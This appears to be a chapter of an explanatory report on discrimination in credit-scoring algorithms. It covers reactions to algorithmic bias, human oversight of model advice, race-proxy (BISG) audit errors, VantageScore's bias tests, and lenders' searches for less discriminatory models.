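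People were probably less outraged by the algorithm because they saw it as less prejudiced. The difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers allowed for how prejudiced participants thought the screener was. In a study of 783 people, the researchers also varied who had written the algorithm. Outrage, rated from 1 to 7, averaged 5.8 when the programmers worked for a company known to be hostile to women, the same as for a human culprit, and 5.0 when they worked for an egalitarian company run by women. The rejected applicants had suffered the same harm in every version. But perceived prejudice does not fully explain the outrage. In another study, describing the algorithm as human-like made it seem more prejudiced but caused no more outrage.

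Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of five Norwegian firms that supply technology to banks and other financial companies. These employees, too, were less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased colleague, and the difference was largest among those who said they knew most about AI.

However, a company that uses an algorithm may still be blamed for discrimination. Participants disliked the use of an algorithm for screening even before they learned of any discrimination, and afterwards they were at least as outraged at a company that used one as at one that did not. In a different study, people who compared two discriminating companies judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54 points against 60. They also gave a company less credit for treating women well if an algorithm was responsible, so a lender may get little praise for a fair score.

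Before judging liability, the participants, all men, had read that the law in question required proof of discriminatory intent. Those who saw no intent in an algorithm and found the company not liable may simply have been applying that rule. The finding shows how much liability can depend on whether the law requires proof of motive, as disparate treatment usually does, or of effects, as disparate impact does.

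Algorithmic decisions may have other effects besides reducing outrage. *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, expect algorithms to treat everyone equally and so are slower to see bias in their decisions. This expectation made people readier to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against a potentially discriminatory outcome. A plausible reason is that when a method seems impartial, a gap in its results looks like a fact about the groups. But applying the same rule to everyone is only one of the three senses of "objective", and it does not make the rule fair. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies of the belief that algorithms discriminate less than people.

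*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, points the opposite way. It reported four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people saw more sexism behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind the same action by a human. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. The conflict suggests that people's assumptions about algorithms can vary with the setting, or change as they hear about more cases of bias.

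People also disagree about what a fair algorithm would do. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared reactions to neutral systems, discriminatory ones and "affirmative" ones, which favour disadvantaged groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative systems as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The ratings differed partly because people disagreed about which groups, if any, were marginalised. A lender that adjusted its score to narrow a racial gap could therefore expect praise from some people and anger from others.

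Most participants in Bigman's studies were online volunteers who earned less than a dollar for judging an imaginary company. Their answers are reasonable evidence of how the public reacts to a news story, which matters if public anger leads to investigations. They are weaker evidence of how regulators react, who have legal tests to apply and more time to decide. The researchers also told all participants that women had received lower ratings. With a credit score, someone has to discover the gap first, and the researchers did not test whether an algorithm makes that harder.

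### More weight for whatever has a number

A score can also affect a decision because it is a number. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants typically chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes. One attribute appeared as a number, and the other as words, letters or a picture.

In one experiment, 2,000 people decided which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance in the company, and the other was more likely to stay. When a rating appeared in words, a key explained them, for example that "likely" meant 70 per cent.

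| Ratings shown as numbers | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2 per cent |
| Neither | 32.7 per cent |
| Both | 27.9 per cent |
| Retention only | 21.8 per cent |

When both ratings were in the same form, around 30 per cent of participants chose the engineer more likely to advance. When only one rating was given as a number, participants more often chose the engineer who did better on that rating, even though the information was the same.

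The effect persisted when money was at stake. Chang and colleagues asked 1,000 people to hire a real person for a trivia quiz and paid them a bonus for each question their hire answered correctly. Participants saw the candidates' results in a maths game and a game about angles, with only one of the two results shown as a number. When that was the maths result, 66.5 per cent chose the candidate who was better at maths, compared with 54.5 per cent when it was the angles result. Maths was the better guide to trivia performance, so people who saw the angles result as a number earned 6 per cent less. Giving extra weight to a number is therefore harmless, or even useful, when the number is the best evidence available, but people also do it when better evidence is available.

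The effect remained when the number was only a range, such as a grade of 83 to 87 per cent shown beside a letter grade, or a restaurant bill of $25 to $45. The experiments therefore do not support the idea that numbers impress people by seeming precise.

Ease of comparison explains more of the effect that scores have on choices. In a choice between two plans for a public park, scores of 75/100 and 25/100 moved choices by 9 percentage points towards the plan with the better score. When the researchers wrote the same scores as 51/68 and 23/92, choices moved about 6 points the other way. In a representative sample of 602 US adults, people who felt comfortable with numbers were more easily influenced by them, while skill with numbers made no difference. Loan officers work with figures every day, so they may be more easily influenced than most people.

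None of the tasks in these experiments involved discrimination, so applying the results to credit requires a further inference. A loan officer can easily see that 640 is lower than 660, but a letter from one applicant's landlord is harder to compare with anything in another applicant's file, even if the letter is better evidence of whether she pays her bills. If members of one group more often have to prove their reliability through letters and explanations, a preference for numbers would put them at a disadvantage, but these experiments didn't test that.

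### Fair and biased advice for professionals

The experiment most relevant to lending involved 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conducted it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

To get applicants whose behaviour they knew, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public, who added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game of trust. In the game, each person received 100 tokens from a lender, which grew to 300, and could return as many as they liked. The researchers used the results to build a hiring model and a lending model, each in two versions. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used sex and nationality,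 and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with fair advice, generic advice or no advice. Bank staff earned what a chosen borrower had returned, and personnel staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The researchers warned those who got generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The earnings below come from the project's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

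| | No advice | Fair advice | Generic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens returned by the chosen borrower | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Tokens returned by the recommended borrower | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums solved by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved by the recommended person | – | 61 | 65 |

The professionals did no better with advice than without it, because they mostly ignored it. Even when a model rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They would have earned more by following the advice, but this comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because the researchers had fitted them to the same 528 people and kept none aside for a final test.

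Participants followed generic advice as often as fair advice. Gaudeul and colleagues take this as a sign that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. But participants gave little weight to either kind of advice, so the experiment had little chance of showing a difference. Their fairness ratings are more informative. They rated the two kinds as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them that the generic advice took sex and nationality into account.

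Advice still had some influence on who was chosen. Professionals without advice tended to favour women and Germans, although the bank staff among them showed no clear preference for either. Fair advice removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. Generic advice made participants less likely to choose Italians. According to the 2024 paper, it also turned the preference for women into one for men. The longer report describes that reversal only among male participants, with a weaker effect among female participants.

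The preferences participants stated before the task, about which kinds of applicant they favoured, also helped predict their choices. When people override a fair model selectively, they can undo some of its benefit. Preferences about sex and nationality affected choices about as much with fair advice as with generic advice or none. The fair model therefore did not make things worse, although one worry was that it would give prejudiced users a reliable baseline to adjust in favour of the people they preferred.

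These participants resemble loan officers much more closely than online volunteers do, but the task was still artificial. Returning tokens in a game is closer to generosity than to repaying a debt. A real officer answers to a manager, can phone the applicant with questions, and usually decides whether one applicant meets a standard.

### Recommendations as cover

Judges in Kentucky responded to recommendations when deciding real cases. The state had used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and in 2011 it became one of the first to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, as The Intercept (2020) reports. In June of that year, judges began to receive a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants whose scores fell on the lower-risk side of a cut-off.

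The economist Albright used this change to separate the effect of a score, which estimates how risky a defendant is, from the effect of a recommendation, which also advises the judge what to do. Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself by comparing cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 50 per cent, although they should have made no difference if judges cared only about predictions.

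Albright attributes this to the criticism judges face for visible mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect less criticism if the official recommendation was to release. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation to protect themselves, even if they don't find the score especially accurate. Judges' comments to the researcher Esthappan, described in techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), fit this explanation. Judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge resulted from poverty or addiction, since an error would do little damage to their reputations. Some also mentioned a lack of time, since hearings often last less than five minutes.

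Black defendants benefited less from the protection, because judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for them than for other defendants with the same score. This is consistent with prejudice, but as in any benchmark test, the judges may have known things that the score left out.

A loan officer faces similar incentives. If Dana's score is 640 and the cut-off is 651, the officer does not have to explain refusing her, but might have to explain approving her because of her rent record if she later defaulted. The officer may therefore make few exceptions, and mainly for applicants who are easy to vouch for. Kentucky's experience also suggests that staff could more easily justify approving people with a good rent record if the lender explicitly recommended it.

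### Human review as a remedy

European law relies partly on people to keep automated systems from discriminating. As Gaudeul and colleagues explain, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. There is a good case for this in lending, because a person can ask why a payment was late and so consider facts missing from the file that a formula relies on. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of credit decisions that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

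People sometimes correct an algorithm's wrong advice, as child welfare staff did in research cited by an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine. The article's authors also describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want the law to require tests of whether human oversight works in a given system.

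Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They believed they could judge individual circumstances better than a model could, but they wanted clearer guidance on when to override one. They also said they never learned how their decisions had turned out. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. A bank that relies on such staff to correct its score would probably have to tell them that doing so is part of their job.

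A lender would also have to check what its staff do with the scores. Suppose a score recommends approving 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and staff may make exceptions for the 100 people in each group who fall just short. They approve 40 of these in group A and 20 in group B. The adverse impact ratio (group B's approval rate divided by group A's) is 1.00 for the score and 520/540, or 0.96, for the final decisions, which would be unlikely to raise concern. Yet a borderline applicant from group A is twice as likely to get an exception as one from group B. Each exception might have a plausible reason, so the lender would find the pattern only if it recorded overrides and compared them by group.

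## Checks on the audits themselves: when the applicant's race is guessed

A lender can compare its exceptions by group only if it knows each applicant's group, and most US lenders outside the mortgage business do not know their applicants' race. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to record it, while Regulation B generally bars other creditors from collecting it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). A lender without this information cannot easily discriminate on purpose, but nobody can easily check whether its score disadvantages one group. Auditors therefore guess people's race, usually from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, and seem to have hidden a racial difference in the accuracy of a national credit score.

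### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Health researchers introduced it in 2008 to study racial disparities in care, and the CFPB later used it to look for discrimination in lending. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname and adjusts it according to where the applicant lives:

P(race r | surname s, place g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum of the same product over all races

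P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r. P(g | r) is the share of all members of race r who live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

With invented census figures, the calculation for Dana might look like this:

| | Share of people with her surname | Members per 100,000 who live in her neighbourhood | Product | Probability |
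|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 per cent | 1 | 0.60 | 21 per cent |
| Black | 35 per cent | 6 | 2.10 | 75 per cent |
| Hispanic | 5 per cent | 2 | 0.10 | 4 per cent |

Dana's surname alone suggests that she is white, but her address makes it much more likely that she is black. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names. If Dana's first name were four times as common among white people as in the other two groups, the probability that she is white would rise to 52 per cent.

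An auditor who puts the probability that Dana is black at 75 per cent still has to decide how to count her. One who gives everyone the most likely label will count her as black, and one who requires at least 80 per cent will leave her out. The method Coots and colleagues used in their study of an online lender would count three quarters of her loan towards the total for black borrowers. According to Xin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that estimates of a gap are highly sensitive to the choice of threshold.

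BISG also depends on an assumption of independence. Among people of the same race, surname must be unrelated to place of residence:

P(g | r, s) = P(g | r)

This often fails because relatives live near each other. If Dana came from a large white family with several households nearby, white people with her surname might be seven times as likely to live in her neighbourhood as white people in general. Using the correct figure would raise her probability of being white from 21 to 66 per cent.

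### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of black applicants. An auditor guesses everyone's race, and 10 per cent of the people labelled white are really black, while 30 per cent of those labelled black are really white. The auditor will calculate these approval rates:

labelled white: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 per cent
labelled black: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66 per cent

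The gap appears to be 12 points when it is really 20. With w and b for the shares of white and black labels that are wrong, the general rule is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − w − b)

The rule holds only if, within each racial group, the lender approves applicants at the same rate whether or not the auditor has labelled them correctly. That is doubtful with BISG. Because it relies on addresses, it is most likely to mislabel black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods and white people who live in mostly black ones. If the neighbourhoods differ in income, these people's finances may be more like their neighbours' than like those of their own group.

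In both versions in the table, the lender approves 840 of 1,050 white applicants and 270 of 450 black applicants, so the true gap is 20 percentage points.

| | Number of people | Approved, if mislabelled people resemble their own group | Approved, if they resemble their neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled white, and white | 900 | 720 | 750 |
| Labelled white, but black | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Labelled black, and black | 350 | 210 | 190 |
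| Labelled black, but white | 150 | 120 | 90 |
| Measured gap | | 12 points | 27 points |

In the last column, the labels are wrong for the same number of people, but the auditor overstates the gap. The formula has in effect sorted applicants by neighbourhood as well as by race, so the measured gap includes some of the difference between neighbourhoods.

### A test on North Carolina voters

Xin and colleagues found both effects in data from North Carolina, where the voter register records names, addresses and self-reported race. They took 1.85 million voters with driving licences from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and assigned each person the average monthly car-insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. The premiums were quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so nobody's own driving or credit history affected the premium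 they were assigned.

The researchers used BIFSG to guess each voter's race and gave each voter the most likely label. The label was wrong for 13.9 per cent of the people labelled white and 26.1 per cent of those labelled black. Nearly a third of all black voters were labelled white.

| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Guessed race, effect of mixing alone | Guessed race, as measured |
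|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported group and compared the guessed groups again. People labelled black then averaged $2.08 more than self-reported white voters. People labelled white averaged $0.37 more than self-reported white voters, because some of them belonged to groups with higher premiums. The gap between the two labelled groups was therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

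Xin and colleagues also proved that mixing reduces the overall spread between groups when there are more than two. The proof assumes that the formula makes about as many mistakes in each direction between any two groups. This was only loosely true in North Carolina, where the formula labeled 140,072 black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as black.

When the researchers used actual premiums, guessing race made the estimated gap between black and white voters 29 per cent too large, while the Hispanic and Asian gaps were still too small. The formula tended to give people the label of whichever group was over-represented in their ZIP code. For every 100 black residents beyond what the state average would predict, the number of black labels rose by about 22 more than the number of black residents. The mistakes were still correlated with premiums after the researchers adjusted for local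 income, poverty and unemployment.

After adjustment for age, sex and these local conditions, guessed race still gave the wrong black-white gap, $2.27 instead of the $1.74 found with self-reported race. The Hispanic and Asian gaps were now within six cents of the correct figures, so an auditor could not have fixed all three gaps by multiplying them by the same number.

This test probably exaggerates the distortion a credit auditor would face. Premiums varied only by age, sex and ZIP code, so a black voter in a mostly white area had the same premium as white neighbours of the same age and sex. Credit scores vary a great deal within a ZIP code. But the direction of the error also varies in studies of mortgages, where researchers can check guesses against recorded race. Xin and colleagues cite two studies in which BISG overstated racial differences and another in which the direction depended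 on how the researchers used the probabilities.

### What the data allow

Chen and colleagues worked out conditions under which guessed race overstates or understates a gap. Xin and colleagues summarise that part of the error comes from differences between neighbourhoods, as in the example with the 27-point gap. Another part comes from how groups fare within the same neighbourhood, for instance if a lender makes a special effort to approve minority applicants there. Guessed race frequently overstates gaps in mortgage data, which suggests that differences between neighbourhoods often matter more than differences within them.

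An auditor usually cannot check these conditions without knowing people's race. Kallus and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed reporting the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Xin and colleagues say their main result is that guessed race generally cannot determine a single figure for the gap.

The totals behind the 12-point gap are consistent with a wide range of true gaps. Suppose the auditor knows that 100 of the 1,000 white labels and 150 of the 500 black labels are wrong, but not which ones. If the lender refused all the black applicants labelled white and approved all the white applicants labelled black, the true gap would be 49 points. If it did the opposite, the approval rate would be 31 points higher for black applicants than for white applicants.

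More accurate race labels narrow the range of possible true gaps. If only 1 per cent of the people labelled white and 3 per cent of those labelled black were mislabelled, the same measured approval rates would imply a true gap of between 8 and 15 percentage points. McCartan and colleagues (2025) produce a single corrected figure by also assuming that, among people of the same race and place who are alike in other recorded ways, surname has no bearing on the outcome. That assumption is plausible for an automated score that never uses names, but less so for a loan officer who reads them.

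### How VantageScore found no bias

VantageScore, the company behind the score of the same name, has repeatedly reported that its scores are free of racial bias, by which it means that they are calibrated across ethnic groups. VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) describes the procedure and recommends that lenders use it on their own portfolios.

The company had no record of borrowers' ethnicity, so it used census data for their ZIP codes. This is cruder than BISG because it ignores names and so treats everyone in a ZIP code alike. The company divided people with credit cards or mortgages into 17 bands by score. In each band, it compared the default rates of black and Hispanic borrowers with that of the whole population. It used a chi-square test, which gives a larger number the less likely a difference is to be due to chance. The company would have counted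 a result above 8.844 in any band as bias, but the highest was 8.307, for black cardholders with scores between 741 and 760.

The limit of 8.844 is high because the company ran 17 tests at once. With the usual limit for a single test, 3.84, chance would produce a false alarm in about one band in 20. The higher limit prevents this, but it can also hide a small difference that runs through many bands. Of the 34 results for black borrowers, eight exceeded 3.84, while chance alone would produce about two.

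We can also look for a consistent difference by adding up the results. If default rates were equal in every band, the total would exceed 33.4 only about 1% of the time. The totals for black borrowers are 37.0 for credit cards and 34.8 for mortgages. The company's own figures therefore give some evidence of a racial difference, but they don't show its size or direction.

VantageScore (2021) repeated the ZIP-code test on data from 2018 to 2020 and again found no significant difference. The company's summary of its 2022 assessment gives all four versions of its score a "Pass" for both black and Hispanic consumers. VantageScore (2023) described its results as "conclusive evidence" of equal treatment. But failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists, especially when the test measures race so roughly.

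These results conflict with those of Bakker and colleagues, who found a racial difference in default among people with the same score. The Federal Reserve had also found a difference in data from 2003 and 2004, but VantageScore's 2022 user guide reported none in data from 2014 to 2016. Either the difference had faded by then or the use of ZIP codes hid it.

Bakker and colleagues repeated the company's analysis on their own data, assigning race by ZIP code, and the difference largely disappeared. It was present when they used the race people had reported on census forms, so it had not faded over time. They concluded that the company got its result mainly because it used ZIP codes.

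Mixing can explain much of this. At a score of 650, 61 per cent of black borrowers and 47 per cent of white borrowers fell seriously behind. Suppose an auditor compares two groups of ZIP codes. Among borrowers with that score, 60 per cent are black in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, and the rest are white. Then 55 per cent fall seriously behind in the first group and 48 per cent in the second, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 7. For it to vanish, people of the same race would also have to repay differently in different places. For example, white residents of mostly black areas might fall behind less often than white borrowers elsewhere with the same score.

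Using ZIP codes hid an error that favoured black borrowers. But the same method could also hide an error against them, so a lender that followed the company's advice could wrongly clear a score that overstated their risk.

The same caution applies to other audits that guess race. Coots and colleagues understated the online lender's shortfall on loans to black borrowers if borrowers whose race was guessed wrongly resemble others of their actual race, but may have overstated it if those borrowers resemble their neighbours. Guessing may also help explain why Albanesi and Vamossy got opposite results for minority borrowers when they guessed race from ZIP codes and when they used recorded race, though the two samples covered different people.

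### Guess, ask, link or report a range

Regulators have turned to guessing race because it is inexpensive and requires nothing from applicants. In 2023 Colorado drafted a rule that would require life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG and test their decisions every year. Any statistically significant gap above a set size would trigger further tests. If that size were 15 points, a company with a true gap of 20 might avoid further tests because its auditor measured only 12. Another company with a true gap of 12 might face them because its applicants lived in different kinds of neighbourhoods, which inflated the measured gap.

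People have also objected to guessing race on legal and privacy grounds. After federal agencies used guessed race in a series of car-loan cases, Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science" in a 2015 report. Critics doubted that such guesses could justify penalties as large as those in the cases. Applicants may also dislike a company assigning them a race without their knowledge, and they have little chance to correct a mistake they never see. Better formulas would make fewer mistakes, but people could still object to having their race guessed.

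Asking applicants their race would give an auditor much better information, and mortgage lenders already do it. The main obstacle for other lenders is Regulation B, which restricts such questions. The argument for the restriction is that staff can't misuse answers that were never collected, and a data breach can't expose them. But a loan officer who meets applicants in person can often guess their race, so the restriction may hinder auditors more than it hinders prejudiced staff. An automated lender could store the answers where neither its employees nor its scoring model could access them.

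Applicants would have to trust the lender enough to state their race. Xin and colleagues mention that consumers are reluctant to give such information and worry about how companies would use it. An applicant who thinks her answer might lead to a refusal has good reason to leave the question blank. People who answer may then differ from those who don't, and an auditor who studies only those who answer could still get the gap between racial groups wrong.

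Linking credit files to official records avoids having to ask people their race again. In the study by Bakker and colleagues, the credit bureau and the Census Bureau matched people through scrambled Social Security numbers, and the Census Bureau checked the results before release to protect confidentiality. But the project combined millions of people's credit, census and tax records, and some of those people might object to that use. The researchers were also not allowed to publish the scoring formula or work it out from the data.

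An ordinary lender cannot simply order such a study, because government agencies control the records and the law limits who may see them. Xin and colleagues point to a British government proposal for trusted third parties that would hold or link the demographic data and run the tests. The company under review would see the results but never anyone's race. This would address much of the concern that lenders might misuse the data, but the public would have to rely on the security and independence of another organisation.

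Reporting a range needs no new data and makes the uncertainty clear. But it doesn't protect the privacy of people whose race an auditor has guessed, and the range may be too wide to settle a legal dispute. If the range ran from −31 to 49 points, a lender could say that it favours black applicants, while its critics could say that it strongly disfavours them. A regulator would need to decide in advance whether to act on the lowest plausible gap, the highest, or something in between.

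Linking to census records is worth the trouble for a score that thousands of lenders use, because one careful study can test the score for all of them. An individual lender would usually learn most by asking applicants their race and keeping the answers from its decision-makers, if the law allowed it. Until the law does, a lender that also offers mortgages could guess the race of its mortgage applicants, compare the guesses with the answers it already has, and use the error rates to calculate a range for its other loans. The lender should allow for larger errors among its card and car-loan customers, because mortgage applicants are not typical borrowers.

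## Interviews with lenders' staff: testing, thresholds and the search for a fairer model

Once a lender has estimated its applicants' race and found a gap, it has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter and whether a different model would narrow it. Lenders rarely publish how they do this, so Black and colleagues interviewed the staff who do it. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. But the teams tested in different ways, and they often couldn't persuade their lenders to use a fairer model if it was slightly less accurate.

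The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations. They spoke to engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for up to an hour each, and promised to conceal their names and employers. Anonymity may have made people more candid, but it also means that nobody can compare their accounts with a lender's files. No one from a smaller lender or a state regulator took part, and people willing to discuss this work may come from firms that take it unusually seriously. The interviews are good evidence of how these people see their work and the obstacles to it, but they don't measure how far the work reduced any lender's gap.

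### From risk rating to disparity test

Suppose Dana's lender has built a new model for car loans. According to the participants, it would first give the model a risk rating. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the most thorough review because they affect customers directly.

To prevent disparate treatment, reviewers then ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. A former regulator said that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not go into a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. This review can still miss combinations of variables, as in the example of the town of houses and flats.

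A high-risk model also gets a disparate impact test. For approvals, lenders commonly use the adverse impact ratio. For interest rates, they can use the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (group's average − reference group's average) / standard deviation among all applicants

At the online lender that Coots and colleagues studied, black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than white borrowers did. If rates there had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standardized mean difference (SMD) would be 0.16.

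Regulators have not said how large a gap must be before a lender has to act, so lenders choose their own thresholds. One lawyer complained that there was still no "concrete, crispy, guidance". The law firm Relman Colfax published one example of thresholds in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), which examined the model of the lending marketplace Upstart. The firm looked for a fairer model if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 or the SMD was above 0.30. A lender with a ratio of 0.85 would have to search under that rule, but not under the four-fifths rule. Official guidance can create a common standard. Black and colleagues report that BISG became the industry's standard method for guessing race after the CFPB published a paper on it.

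Some lenders use quite different tests, or none. One lawyer's employer compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the difference worse. This is close to a calibration test for whole groups, so the lender that rated everyone in group B at 40 per cent would pass. Another lawyer's bank often skips statistical testing when a model uses ordinary credit data, partly because it isn't sure what it would change. An engineer said that lenders mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

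In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that the usual focus on approval rates and interest rates neglects differences in how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group, and that it has held back the use of machine learning and new kinds of data. For instance, an adverse impact ratio would not reveal that thin credit files make a score noisier for one group.

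### Why equally accurate models can differ

A lender whose model fails the test may look for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that serves the same purpose about as well but with a smaller gap between groups. Such models often exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) discusses this phenomenon, known as model multiplicity.

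Suppose a lender has 200 borderline applicants and money for 100 loans. Half the applicants have short credit histories and low card balances, and the other half have long histories and high balances. Ten in each half will default.

| | From group A | From group B | Will default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, low balances | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Long history, high balances | 70 | 30 | 10 |

A model that gives more weight to balances will approve the first half, and one that gives more weight to length of history will approve the second. The lender has ten defaults either way, but group B gets 70 loans under one model and 30 under the other.

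Differences like this can arise by chance, because training usually involves some randomness, such as which past loans the builder samples. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models on public data about incomes, jobs and mortgages. Among models built by the same method from the same data, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 per cent. They used samples of only 3,000 people, but lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, which would probably make their models more alike.

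### Two ways to search

Most participants who described a search used "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the gap and accuracy, then puts the variable back and moves on to the next. With 20 variables, this produces 20 alternatives out of about a million possible combinations. The method also works poorly when variables overlap. If the lender removes the age of the oldest account, the model may recover much of the same information from the average age of all accounts. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer works.

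A few participants described a much wider search, in which the lender trains thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings. It then picks the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1 to 2 per cent of the best. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest comparing different families of model, such as logistic regression and random forests, as a less resource-intensive alternative or addition to fine-tuning one family.

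Suppose a search leaves Dana's lender with four candidates. Each would approve 60 per cent of white applicants, and 10,000 black applicants apply.

| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | – | 0.76 | 4,560 |
| 2 | 0.799 | 0.1 per cent | 0.79 | 4,740 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 1.5 per cent | 0.85 | 5,100 |
| 4 | 0.770 | 3.8 per cent | 0.93 | 5,580 |

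A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will choose model 1. A lender that accepts a loss of up to 1 per cent will choose model 2, up to 2 per cent model 3, and up to 5 per cent model 4. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 per cent means another 360 black applicants get loans.

The result also depends on how the lender measures the loss. If it measures improvement over guessing, model 3's 0.288 is 4 per cent below model 1's 0.300, and a lender with a 2 per cent tolerance would reject model 3. The participants' firms variously used AUC, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), simple accuracy and forecasts of dollars lost.

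The table covers only one group. A model that helps black applicants might make things worse for women or older people, and engineers said it was hard to reduce every gap at once. Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative that created a significant new gap for another group or significantly widened an existing one.

### A wall between builders and testers

At many lenders, the people who build a model aren't allowed to see data on applicants' race, and sometimes they aren't allowed to see the results of the bias tests, which a separate team runs. The aim is to keep race out of the model, since using it could be disparate treatment. But one engineer said that when a model failed, its builders would be told to change it but not what was wrong with it. Black and colleagues heard that some people had left their jobs over this arrangement.

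Separating the people who build a model from those who test it for bias made more sense when models were small and easy to rebuild. With a complex model, the builders have to spend a lot of time explaining it to the testers, and then guess at a correction. Some lenders now let one team do both jobs in sequence, finishing the most accurate model before testing it for bias. Another lender gives its builders a tool that reports the size of a gap between groups without showing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone who made 150 small changes and checked the gap after each could start to work out the demographic data.

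The same legal worry discourages lenders from using race during training, even to reduce a gap, although research suggests that doing so works better than ignoring race. Black and colleagues think lenders overestimate the legal risk. One engineer's firm trains many models without race and uses demographic data only afterwards, to compare them, a compromise its lawyers accepted. Another engineer's firm had gone further and used adversarial networks, which use a second model to reduce bias in the first. The engineer said this worked far better than drop-one.

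### What a search can achieve

A lender might argue that an accurate model must produce a gap if one group defaults more often. Laufer and colleagues proved that this is true only above a certain level of accuracy. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as

U = share of repayers approved − λ × share of defaulters approved

where λ is the weight the lender gives to bad loans. In the lending example from the section on mathematical results, the lender approved 1,080 of 1,400 repayers and 120 of 600 defaulters. With λ = 1, its score has a usefulness of 0.77 − 0.20 = 0.57.

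A lender with perfect foresight would approve all 800 repayers in group A and all 600 in group B, for a usefulness of 1. The cheapest way for it to equalise approval rates would be to refuse 200 repayers in group A, which would lower its usefulness to 1,200/1,400, or 0.86. The general formula for this threshold is

U* = 1 − min(n_A / repayers, λ × n_B / defaulters) × (difference in repayment rates)

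where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, and A repays more often. Here it gives 1 − 0.714 × 0.20 = 0.86. For any model at or below the threshold, some set of decisions has no gap and is at least as useful. The lender's 0.57 is far below it. But finding those decisions may require knowing in advance who will repay. The theorem defeats the claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable, without giving the lender a better model.

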